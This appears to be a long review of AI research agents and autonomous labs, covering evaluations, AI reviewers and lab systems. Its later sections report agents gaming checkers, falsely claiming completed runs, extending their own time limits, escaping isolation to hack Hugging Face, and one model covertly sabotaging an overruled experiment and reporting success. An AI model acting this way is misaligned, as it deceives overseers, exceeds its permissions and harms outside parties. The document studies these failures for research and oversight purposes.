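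To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its native scaffold. The earlier agent had underspent, but this one used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its chosen solution at scale or writing the paper. It did find a real dataset with a data shift, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Otherwise, nearly all the same failures recurred.

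### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents succeeded 30% of the time, as the median forecaster expected, both attempts would still fail 49% of the time, so the scores alone are only weak evidence against the forecast. The logs are better evidence because the same mistakes appear in both projects, and again with another model and scaffold.

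The graders were not neutral either. They knew an AI system had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unmistakably poor, and they have released the agent's Personas paper so that other experts can judge it. The AI reviews partly support their judgment. These reviews contain many of the same criticisms, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision.

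The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. It recruited collaborators with other views and published their disagreements, for instance over whether the agents lacked creativity or were unable to abandon an early conclusion. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team say they would like people who disagree with them to help run future tests.

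A better scaffold might have prevented some of the failures. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news story, reports that outside experts made this point and thought the system had too few guardrails. The run in Codex partly addresses this criticism, as does an attempt to have Claude Fable 5 redesign the scaffold, which brought little improvement. But the team spent less effort adapting Codex than OpenClaw, and 11 of the 12 forecasters thought a stronger scaffold would or might make up for a failure.

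A more basic gap is the lack of a human comparison. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and nobody knows what a good researcher would have produced in six days. Time was probably not the main constraint, since the Opus agents left so much of their budget unused. The requirement to hand in a paper may have mattered more, because an agent with no positive result had little choice but to write up a negative one.

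Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

### Newer models and other sciences

Kirgis and colleagues mention a parallel study by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who had experts compare AI-written papers in the natural sciences with published originals. Contamination is a greater risk in that design, because an agent might find the original.

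*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this risk and used newer models. Ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, and the agents saw these before they started. The agents had no time limit, and if one stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times.

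Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. These are the results for five of the agents, each of which wrote 15 papers:

| Model | Passed every integrity check | Met at least 90% of the success conditions | Falsely claimed to have completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
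| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 4 | 1 |

No paper passed, partly because the marking was strict. A single failed item failed a paper, and 128 of the 135 papers lacked some required file or record, such as a timestamped plan. GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the items specific to the research direction. If a paper had 20 such items and passed each one independently at that rate, it would pass them all only 3% of the time. More seriously, 83 papers missed the scientific targets themselves. As in the shadow evaluations, there was no human comparison.

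The scientists set the standard, but GPT-6 Astra did the grading, and it was also one of the models tested and came first. A model may grade work more leniently when it resembles its own, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is less certain than the finding that every agent failed.

Claude Opus 4.8 does much worse here than in the shadow evaluations, where its agents did no significant reward hacking. One reason is that Lee and colleagues count any false claim, even one that doesn't look like an attempt to win a better review. In one project, for example, Fable 5 planned a set of runs but left four of them out of the launch program. It then wrote a completion checker that used the program's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. This looks more like carelessness than deceit, but someone relying on an unattended run would still get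 a paper describing experiments that were never run. The agents in the shadow evaluations may also have been more careful because they were told to double-check subagents.

The team read the logs of 64 projects and found that the agents checked their own work too leniently in 58. In 34, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it, as the TabPFN agent had done. In 21, the agent reduced the scope of the task without saying so. GPT-5.6 Sol's papers were much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, although it took a median of 2.9 hours per paper and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 19.5. Even for the same agent, longer runs were no more likely to meet the conditions.

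### Whether AI can do the judging

Expert grading takes days per paper, so developers would like AI reviewers to do it. Reliable AI reviewers would also let them train research agents by trial and error, as they already do on tasks that a program can score.

Yamada and colleagues compared their automated reviewer with human reviewing. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on papers that a conference accepted and papers that it rejected. On this measure, the reviewer did as well on ICLR papers as the second NeurIPS committee had done in predicting the first committee's decisions. But it made the opposite kind of mistake:

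| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it would accept | Share of accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

This matters when most papers are weak. Suppose 10 out of 100 AI-written papers deserve acceptance and the same error rates apply. The human committee would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, while the automated reviewer would accept 8 good ones and 47 bad ones. The automated reviewer's error rates may be even worse on AI-written papers, since Ding and colleagues cite audits in which AI reviewers gave these papers inflated scores and rewarded confident but exaggerated claims.

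AI reviewers are better at finding faults. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of quality, an agent running GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. However, different AI reviewers tended to raise the same points, so adding more of them produces fewer new criticisms than adding more people. For this reason, Bisht and colleagues argue that people should still make the final decision.

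Finding flaws and judging which ones matter are separate skills. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviews mentioned the flaws that human graders considered fatal, but listed them among many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. It is also unclear whether the agents' own reviewer can recognise good work. Both papers it reviewed were bad, so, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, it may reject everything.

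TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), measures judgment more directly. The model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the one it thinks experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the test includes only judgments they were strongly confident in. On the resulting 92 pairs, the team estimates that a human would agree with the researchers' preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

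One reader of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The test also uses the researchers' preferences as the correct answers, but only the outcome of the research could show which proposal was better.

ScientistTwo, a system from Google, depends heavily on AI judges. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, along with the papers' code. For each problem, the system looks for weaknesses in the published method, tries ideas for improving it, and writes a paper about the best idea. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer then scores the draft out of 10. If the score is below 8, the system runs further experiments to answer the criticisms and revises the paper.

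ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems, with a median gain of 7.7%. A program measures these gains, so they don't depend on an AI reviewer's opinion. They could still be inflated, because the system picks its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark. If it reports results on the same data, part of the gain will be luck, as in the example of the 20 equally good methods. Nam and colleagues reproduced the scores in all 49 papers they audited, but rerunning the code would not reveal this problem.

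The claim that the papers are of publishable quality rests mainly on two AI reviewers. ScholarPeer accepted 92% of the 86 papers, but ScientistTwo had revised them to satisfy ScholarPeer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which ScientistTwo had not used, accepted 72%. Its acceptance rate falls to 58% if the 21 failed problems are included.

The danger of using one judge both to guide revisions and to grade them is that a paper may come to suit the judge without getting better. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, warns that a more capable AI scientist doesn't solve the problem if the reviewer rewards the wrong changes. There is a hint of this in the results for the 49 ScientistTwo papers that started from prominent ICML papers:

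| Rounds of revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 24 |
| 1 | 39 | 36 |
| 2 | 46 | 34 |

The first round satisfied both reviewers, so it probably improved the papers. After the second, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. The reviewers also disagree about how ScientistTwo's papers compare with the human papers they started from. ScholarPeer accepted 94% of ScientistTwo's papers and 80% of the human ones, while the Stanford reviewer accepted 69% of ScientistTwo's and 97% of the human ones.

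Even the Stanford reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation", according to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026). It is somewhat selective, since it rejected every paper by seven earlier systems, including Zochi and The AI Scientist. But it was the most lenient of the outside tools in the shadow evaluations, where it recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts later rejected. Both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

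## Experiments in physical laboratories

Physical experiments can correct an AI system in a way that reviewers can't, because a measurement comes out the same however well the hypothesis is written. But somebody has to prepare the samples, keep the machines running and work out what the measurements mean. In a self-driving laboratory, software and robots do most of this work in a closed loop:

- An algorithm or a language model proposes an experiment, taking earlier results into account.
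- Software converts the proposal into machine instructions, such as volumes to dispense and temperatures to hold.
- Robots carry out the instructions, and instruments measure the outcome.
- Software turns the raw signal into a result, such as which compound a powder contains.
- The result feeds into the next proposal.

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new inorganic materials. Robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays. At first, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. The robots can't always recover from a jammed rack or a spilled sample, so a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. Benchmarks that replay recorded data leave out these failures. The A-Lab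 now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, though people still set the direction of its research.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data showed that the A-Lab had made them.

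The second question arose because the A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each structure produces a characteristic pattern. But a baked powder often contains several compounds, and closely related crystals can have nearly identical patterns. A person or program has to select the combination of structures that best fits the measured pattern.

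*Nature* later published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues that set out both concerns. A manual re-analysis of the X-ray patterns supported the automated conclusions for 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive, and the team removed them from the count. The correction also explained that "new" had meant new to the platform that predicted the materials, not necessarily new to science.

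Most of the identifications therefore held up, but the claim that made the paper famous did not hold up as first stated. The robots and the X-ray machine had worked, but there were problems in how the results were interpreted, as there were when Adam misidentified a yeast gene. More experiments of the same kind would not have shown whether chemists already knew a material, because that requires a literature search.

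### Improving a fixed measure

The simplest job for a closed loop is to improve a number that people have chosen. In February, OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced such a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells, in a mixture whose many ingredients affect yield and cost. People chose the goal of making protein more cheaply, GPT-5 designed the mixtures, analysed the data and formed new hypotheses, and Ginkgo's robots handled the liquids and measured the results.

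R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 reactions over six months, or about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best and 27% more protein per litre. If both figures have the same baseline, the higher yield alone would have cut the cost per gram by 21%, and the mixture must also have become about 24% cheaper per litre.

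The cost of $422 per gram is for a fluorescent protein that researchers often use as a test case. Because the protein glows, a machine can measure the yield quickly, and a misreading is less likely than with X-ray patterns. The cheaper recipe is useful, but it does not establish that GPT-5 understood why the recipe worked, or that the recipe would work for other proteins.

### Testing hypotheses about yeast

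Eve, the robot that succeeded Adam, now tests explanations as well as drugs. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to it. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the new experimental loop.

Software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns, then linked these patterns to amino acid levels in strains that each lacked one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that extra arginine, an amino acid, would make yeast more sensitive to caffeine, because resistance to caffeine was associated with low arginine levels.

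For each hypothesis Eve was to test, GPT-4o wrote several experimental plans and a second language-model agent picked the best. A person checked the plan for safety, and a third agent then turned it into machine-readable instructions. The robots grew yeast for 20 hours with and without the stressful chemical and the added nutrient, and a mass spectrometer measured what had accumulated in the cells. Each experiment also included a control, usually another amino acid that the model did not predict would matter.

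The system evaluated nine hypotheses. In three, the added compound changed the yeast's resistance in the predicted direction and the control did not have the same effect. Arginine made caffeine more harmful, glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, and aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid. Only the arginine experiment also showed the added compound building up in the cells as the hypothesis assumed, so the other two predictions may have been correct even though the mechanism behind them was wrong.

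Six experiments found a statistically significant interaction between the compound and the stress. The predicted direction was correct in three of them, which is the average result expected from guessing. Six is a small number, and an unexpected interaction can still be a discovery, but so far there is little evidence that Eve's hypotheses predict the direction of an effect.

Eve used one result to form a new hypothesis. After an experiment with formic acid, software looked for substances in the cells that were associated with better growth and picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. A much more surprising result of the same experiment was that alanine, the control, almost cancelled the acid's effect. A biologist might well have pursued that first, but Eve's procedure had no step for following up an unexpected result from a control.

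People set the scope of the research, prepared the stock solutions, moved some plates by hand and carried files between machines that had no network connection. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needed no other intellectual input. Ross King, the study's senior author, says in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) that people remain essential for setting priorities, judging wider significance and overseeing ethics.

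### A drug candidate for macular degeneration

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, had more freedom to choose what to investigate but had no robots. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms that a laboratory could test. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help cells behind the retina engulf and clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis.

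Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 possible treatments, and the researchers tested the top five. Robin had suggested giving the cells fragments of light-sensing cells to engulf, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. The researchers then uploaded the measurements and told Robin what kind of analysis to do.

The analysis identified Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called rho kinase. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes the drug affected. It also proposed a second round of candidates, ten of which the researchers tested. The best was ripasudil, another rho kinase inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

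According to Robin's analysis, ripasudil raised phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in untreated cells. A human analysis of the same experiment put it at 1.75 times. Both analyses showed that the drug worked, but Robin's figure is more than four times the human one. In this kind of test, the analyst has to decide which signals come from single, living cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can affect the conclusion. Robin can run ten separate analyses and look for a consensus, which reduces random variation but won't remove a mistake that all ten share.

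*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) calls the project's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". This is slightly too strong because people replaced part of the test and Robin's data analysis relied heavily on prompts written by experts. An update to the post reports that *Nature* published the work in May 2026, with tests in human retinal stem cells and a second drug candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

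The originality of the ripasudil idea is also debatable. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. In a commentary reported by Clinlabint, Olivier Elemento says that the tested hypotheses from Robin and a similar Google system largely recombine published facts. A good recombination could still help patients, and Ghareeb and colleagues give examples of drugs whose new uses took researchers a decade or more to notice. But nobody yet knows whether ripasudil will help. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

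### Starting from a broad theme

Optics is well suited to systems that choose their own questions, because a computer can change and measure a beam of light without anyone handling a sample. In *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected a system called Qiushi Discovery Engine to a laser, a device that shapes the beam, a diffuser that scrambles it, and cameras.

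Qiushi began with two assigned tasks. It reproduced a published experiment on different equipment in about six hours, then took about three hours to design and run a test of a theory that, as far as the team knows, nobody had tested in optics. During the first task, an agent acting as critic flagged a claim about reconstructing images as possibly unsupported by the data. Qiushi ran another experiment and limited its conclusion when the result was negative.

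For the third task, people supplied only a theme, optical computing for AI. Qiushi worked for 21.5 hours and made 3,242 calls to language models. It dropped its first idea as too close to earlier work and then developed three more. The second of its four ideas became the final project, though the main text does not state whether the system or a person chose it.

The idea was to use light to compare two inputs. Suppose that one input sends light of amplitude *A* to a point on the camera and the other sends light of amplitude *B*. Both are complex numbers, which record the phase of the light as well as its strength. If the system shifts the phase of the second beam by *φ*, the camera records the intensity

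*I*(*φ*) = |*A* + e^(i*φ*)*B*|² = |*A*|² + |*B*|² + 2 Re(e^(i*φ*)*A*\**B*)

where *A*\* is the complex conjugate of *A* and Re means the real part. The first two terms each depend on one input, while the last depends on both. Measuring at four phases isolates the product *A*\**B*:

*I*(0) − *I*(π) = 4 Re(*A*\**B*)

*I*(3π/2) − *I*(π/2) = 4 Im(*A*\**B*)

Language models do something similar in a step called attention, where they multiply representations of two pieces of text to measure how relevant one is to the other.

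One test was whether the signal could show if two inputs matched. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this, but a product can. If each input is +1 or −1, the product is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. The optical signal passed with four possible inputs. In a second test with eight, it preserved three kinds of relationship between inputs, while each of two comparison methods lost one.

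Yang, Chen and colleagues describe this as a previously unreported physical mechanism. The interference behind it is textbook physics, so the novelty lies mainly in using it to compare pieces of data. The team suggests the mechanism could lead to faster and more efficient AI hardware, but both experiments tested only whether the signal contains the right information. The claim of novelty is the team's own, and the A-Lab's history is a good reason to have outside specialists check it.

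A second optical system, AHOIS, is partly similar to Qiushi. In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AHOIS what else its equipment could do. It proposed that the speckled light scattered back from an object, normally a nuisance, might be used to identify the object without forming an image. A critic agent made it specify in advance what would count against the idea. A classifier trained on the measurements then recognised handwritten digits 77% of the time. A human supervisor could veto unsafe actions, correct plans that the hardware could not execute, and comment on uncertain interpretations.

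### The argument that agents are not built for natural science

In May 2026, Bisht and colleagues raised four objections to the idea that more capable models and better scaffolds will be enough to make AI systems for scientific discovery autonomous. They exempt mathematics because it has proof assistants. Their main example is the search for solid electrolytes, the materials that would carry charged atoms through a safer kind of battery.

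AI works best on problems with plenty of data and a measurable quantity to optimise, so researchers may neglect important questions that lack both. A system can search for an electrolyte that conducts well, but a person has to decide whether conductivity matters more than stability or ease of manufacture. Hao and colleagues, cited by Bisht and colleagues, analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.6%. This evidence is indirect because it concerns AI tools in general, not autonomous agents.

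Journals mostly publish successes, so the data used to train models includes few failed experiments. In a 2016 study, a model trained partly on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals, which suggests that records of failures are valuable.

The third objection is that post-training narrows the range of ideas a model proposes. Developers train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer familiar ones. Bisht and colleagues think this makes a model less likely to propose ideas that contradict the consensus.

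Many benchmarks reward a single correct prediction and involve no physical experiment, so a system can score well without ever having to revise its model when a material behaves unexpectedly.

To look for narrowing, the team gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from four companies. Each model wrote ten new hypotheses extending each paper. Software then converted every hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with a maximum score of 1.

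| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between hypotheses from the same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between hypotheses from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of distinct ideas: ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of distinct ideas: one from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The effective number of hypotheses is their Vendi score, which would be 1 for ten identical hypotheses and 10 for ten completely unrelated ones. Asking ten models instead of one therefore raises the effective number by only about 0.5.

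This is good evidence that consulting several models is a poor substitute for consulting people with different backgrounds. It is weaker evidence that models are less original than scientists, because the figures compare models only with each other. All ten hypotheses extend the same paper, so some similarity is inevitable, and ten scientists might also score well below 10. A comparison of finished models also cannot show that post-training caused the similarity, since the models were also trained on much of the same literature. Bisht and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with their explanation.

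They also consider the reply that human scientists are biased too. They answer that other people correct a scientist's biases through criticism and replication, and that models with similar reasoning can't do this for one another.

### How the laboratory results bear on the argument

Bisht and colleagues call a system a co-scientist rather than an autonomous scientist if people still specify the problem, carry out the experiments, or interpret the results. By that definition, most of these systems are co-scientists.

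| System | Who specified the problem | Who ran the experiments | Who interpreted the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | People | Robots | GPT-5 |
| Eve | People set the scope; Eve chose the hypotheses | Robots, with some manual help | Statistical software; people judged the wider significance |
| Robin | People named the disease; Robin chose the mechanism | People | Robin, with instructions from experts |
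| Qiushi, third task | People gave a theme; Qiushi developed the questions | Qiushi | Qiushi |

Qiushi comes closest to being an exception, and it weakens the claim that people always choose the problem before the system starts. But Qiushi and AHOIS both looked for things that an existing instrument could do, and Bisht and colleagues criticise this habit of starting with the tool and then finding a use for it. Neither system had to decide whether its question mattered more than others that a laboratory could study.

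The lack of published failures looks easier to fix. Eve stores every result in a database, including those that contradict its hypotheses. It rejected its ninth hypothesis without a new experiment because an earlier control had already produced the relevant data. Laboratories that record everything automatically could produce the data that Bisht and colleagues say models need. Bisht and colleagues also propose a public register of AI-generated hypotheses. Practical knowledge, such as how to free a jammed rack, will probably be harder to collect.

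The evidence is mixed on whether these systems produce too narrow a range of ideas. Robin's first success came from a class of drugs that the literature it read had already pointed to. Eve's hypotheses came from a search for patterns in data, so the similarity between language models does not directly limit them, though the data came from published research.

Eve fitted a new model to its measurements and used that model to choose what to test, and GPT-5 adjusted its recipes over six months. Bisht and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that current agentic systems "have no mechanism" for using physical results to revise their computational models. A more defensible objection is that systems revise their ideas only in ways their designers foresaw, and Eve's neglect of alanine supports it.

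These are also demonstrations that the developers chose to publish, so they can't provide a success rate. In their review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and four colleagues (2026) call the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal". Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, and Eve evaluated only nine of the 1,933 hypotheses it generated. When a laboratory can test so few hypotheses, choosing which ones to test matters more than how many the system can generate. Eve made most of those choices by taking the hypothesis with the largest statistical weight for each amino acid.

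## What happened when systems were left to run

In most laboratory demonstrations, people set the task and the system stopped once it had an answer. Researchers have also left agents running for days or weeks with much looser instructions, or with nobody watching. The cases reported in 2026 range from a productive few weeks of theoretical research to an attack on another company's computers.

### The Purdue swarms

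Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, had built several generations of tools that kept a researcher closely involved in an agent's work, but none of the tools got far enough for them to judge the results. They then tried letting agents work without a researcher closely involved. They gave the agents a scope, from a single topic to an entire field, and asked for original, correct and useful results. The agents chose the problems themselves and could collect papers, install software and start other agents. An agent with no memory of the work had to review each result. In one prompt, the researchers called a publishable result "a milestone, not a stopping point" and told the agents to continue until someone interrupted them or they reached their usage limits.

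Most of the runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All the runs took place on one computer, and thousands of agents took part over a few weeks. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

| Field | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimisation with curved relationships and some whole-number variables) | 22 | 14 | 937 |
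| Quantum interior-point methods (optimisation algorithms for quantum computers) | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together and break apart) | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| Catalysis | 8 proposed experimental programmes | None | 33 |

Most of the claimed results are modest steps beyond published work. One thermodynamics draft is about how large a heat reservoir must be before a system of size *N* behaves as if the reservoir were infinite. Earlier work showed that a reservoir of order *N*² is enough, but the draft claims that for certain systems the true threshold is of order *N*^(3/2), which for *N* = 1,000,000 is a thousand times smaller. A few drafts are more ambitious, including one that claims to disprove a published conjecture in optimisation, with a proof in Lean.

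Gusev and Bernal Neira had checked only part of this output when they released it, and they don't say how much. They found no major scientific error in what they checked, but they expect some drafts to fail a full review. They also hadn't confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. If each of the 53 potential papers and programmes took three working days to review, one person would need more than seven months to review them all. Even at pay-per-use prices, each item cost roughly $300 to produce, so checking one would probably cost more.

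The agents did catch some serious mistakes themselves. They had built a program to certify lower bounds, which guarantee that no solution to an optimisation problem has a value below a certain number. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 standard test problems. In a later audit, another agent found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents withdrew the claim, repaired the program and rechecked the old records, of which 188 passed. A new set of runs then certified bounds for 203 problems. Nobody has shown any of the rejected bounds to be false, but the agents had not justified them properly.

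Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of before either of them had looked at the work. This is encouraging, but also to be expected when people have reviewed so little. A small piece of outside evidence comes from a published analysis of a quantum algorithm, which the agents said failed in two places. Its authors replied that they already knew of at least one error and were preparing a revision.

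The two researchers still intervened in the runs. They restarted sessions, asked for papers and formal proofs, and chose which topics the agents should write up, relying on the agents' recommendations. They conclude that their earlier involvement had mostly slowed the agents down. However, they did most of the new work with GPT-6 Astra, which came out only in September, so some of the improvement may have come from the newer model.

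### The DeepMind swarm

Google DeepMind set up 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to study how they would collaborate on mathematics. The agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, some of them easy and others still open. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents could post on a bulletin board and message each other privately. Whenever an automatic checker accepted a proof, the system copied it into a library that all the agents could read. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

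In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a flaw in the checker that let the agent pass off false solutions as proofs. Other agents found these solutions in the library and copied the trick. Within 27 minutes, the checker had accepted solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the DeepMind paper's division of the agents into four groups:

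- 62 never noticed the flaw, because the problems ran out so quickly.
- 24 refused to use it and protested.
- 9 used it and ignored the instructions.
- 5 hesitated at first but then used it.

The 14% in The Next Web's headline is a share of all 100 agents, including 62 that never faced the choice. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37%) cheated. Some of the agents that cheated also reported the flaw and suggested repairs.

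The agents that changed their minds had seen others cheat without penalty. One wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The rules also gave each problem to the first agent whose solution passed, so an agent working on a genuine proof could lose the problem to another agent's false proof.

The protesting agents warned others, boycotted the task or asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats. One confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, reported it and quit. None of this stopped the cheating, because the agents could not dispute a solution or remove it from the library. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over.

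The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs. It also reports that the researchers argue a better checker would not solve the problem, because designers would always have another flaw to fix. They think a swarm also needs rules for settling disputes and penalties that increase with each offence. That argument is weaker for mathematics than for most fields. Lean itself is a very strong verifier, and Adamczewski and Bloom have shown how to recheck every proof in a program that the agents can't reach. The ability to challenge a result matters much more in fields without such a verifier.

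### The AI Scientist's time limit

In 2024, The AI Scientist could edit the code for its own machine-learning experiments. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the system's developers set a two-hour limit for running the code. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

The developers described other problems in their 2024 paper. In one run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in. In another, it saved nearly a terabyte of model copies. They attributed such problems to a lack of sandboxing, meaning software barriers that restrict what a program can reach or change. The system could edit the code that set its time limit, so changing the limit took no special skill or elaborate plan.

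This kind of problem is fairly easy to prevent. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a research system whose coding agent can adjust its own time limit, but only up to a fixed maximum. Separate limits apply to storage.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products and no internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to message each other and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test. Independent investigators cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira found that about 1,200 agents used the agents' message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 took part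 in the attack.

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. A security alert led investigators to the activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents set up the message board used in the attack.

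The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had answers the scoring program would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it also checked how they had found those answers. Some agents refused to take part. One other agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused, but continued after another agent told it to go ahead.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the further intrusions into OpenAI's own network up to 19 July.

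### Covert changes to research

Agents in these incidents broke rules while trying to complete a task. An agent might also undermine a task because it objects to it, and if it hides this, the researchers may trust a false result. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for this behaviour in simulations.

In the researchers' scenario, an AI company wants to change a model in a way that affects the model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent responsible for running the experiment learns from the project's records that it has already objected out of concern for the model's welfare, and that the project leader overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another model classified the results.

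Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs. It told the team in eight of them and hid what it had done in the other 11. In one of the covert runs, it made sure that the planned change had no effect, then reported that the experiment had completed successfully. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200. In about a third of their runs, these 11 models interfered openly, blocking or changing the experiment without permission but telling the team.

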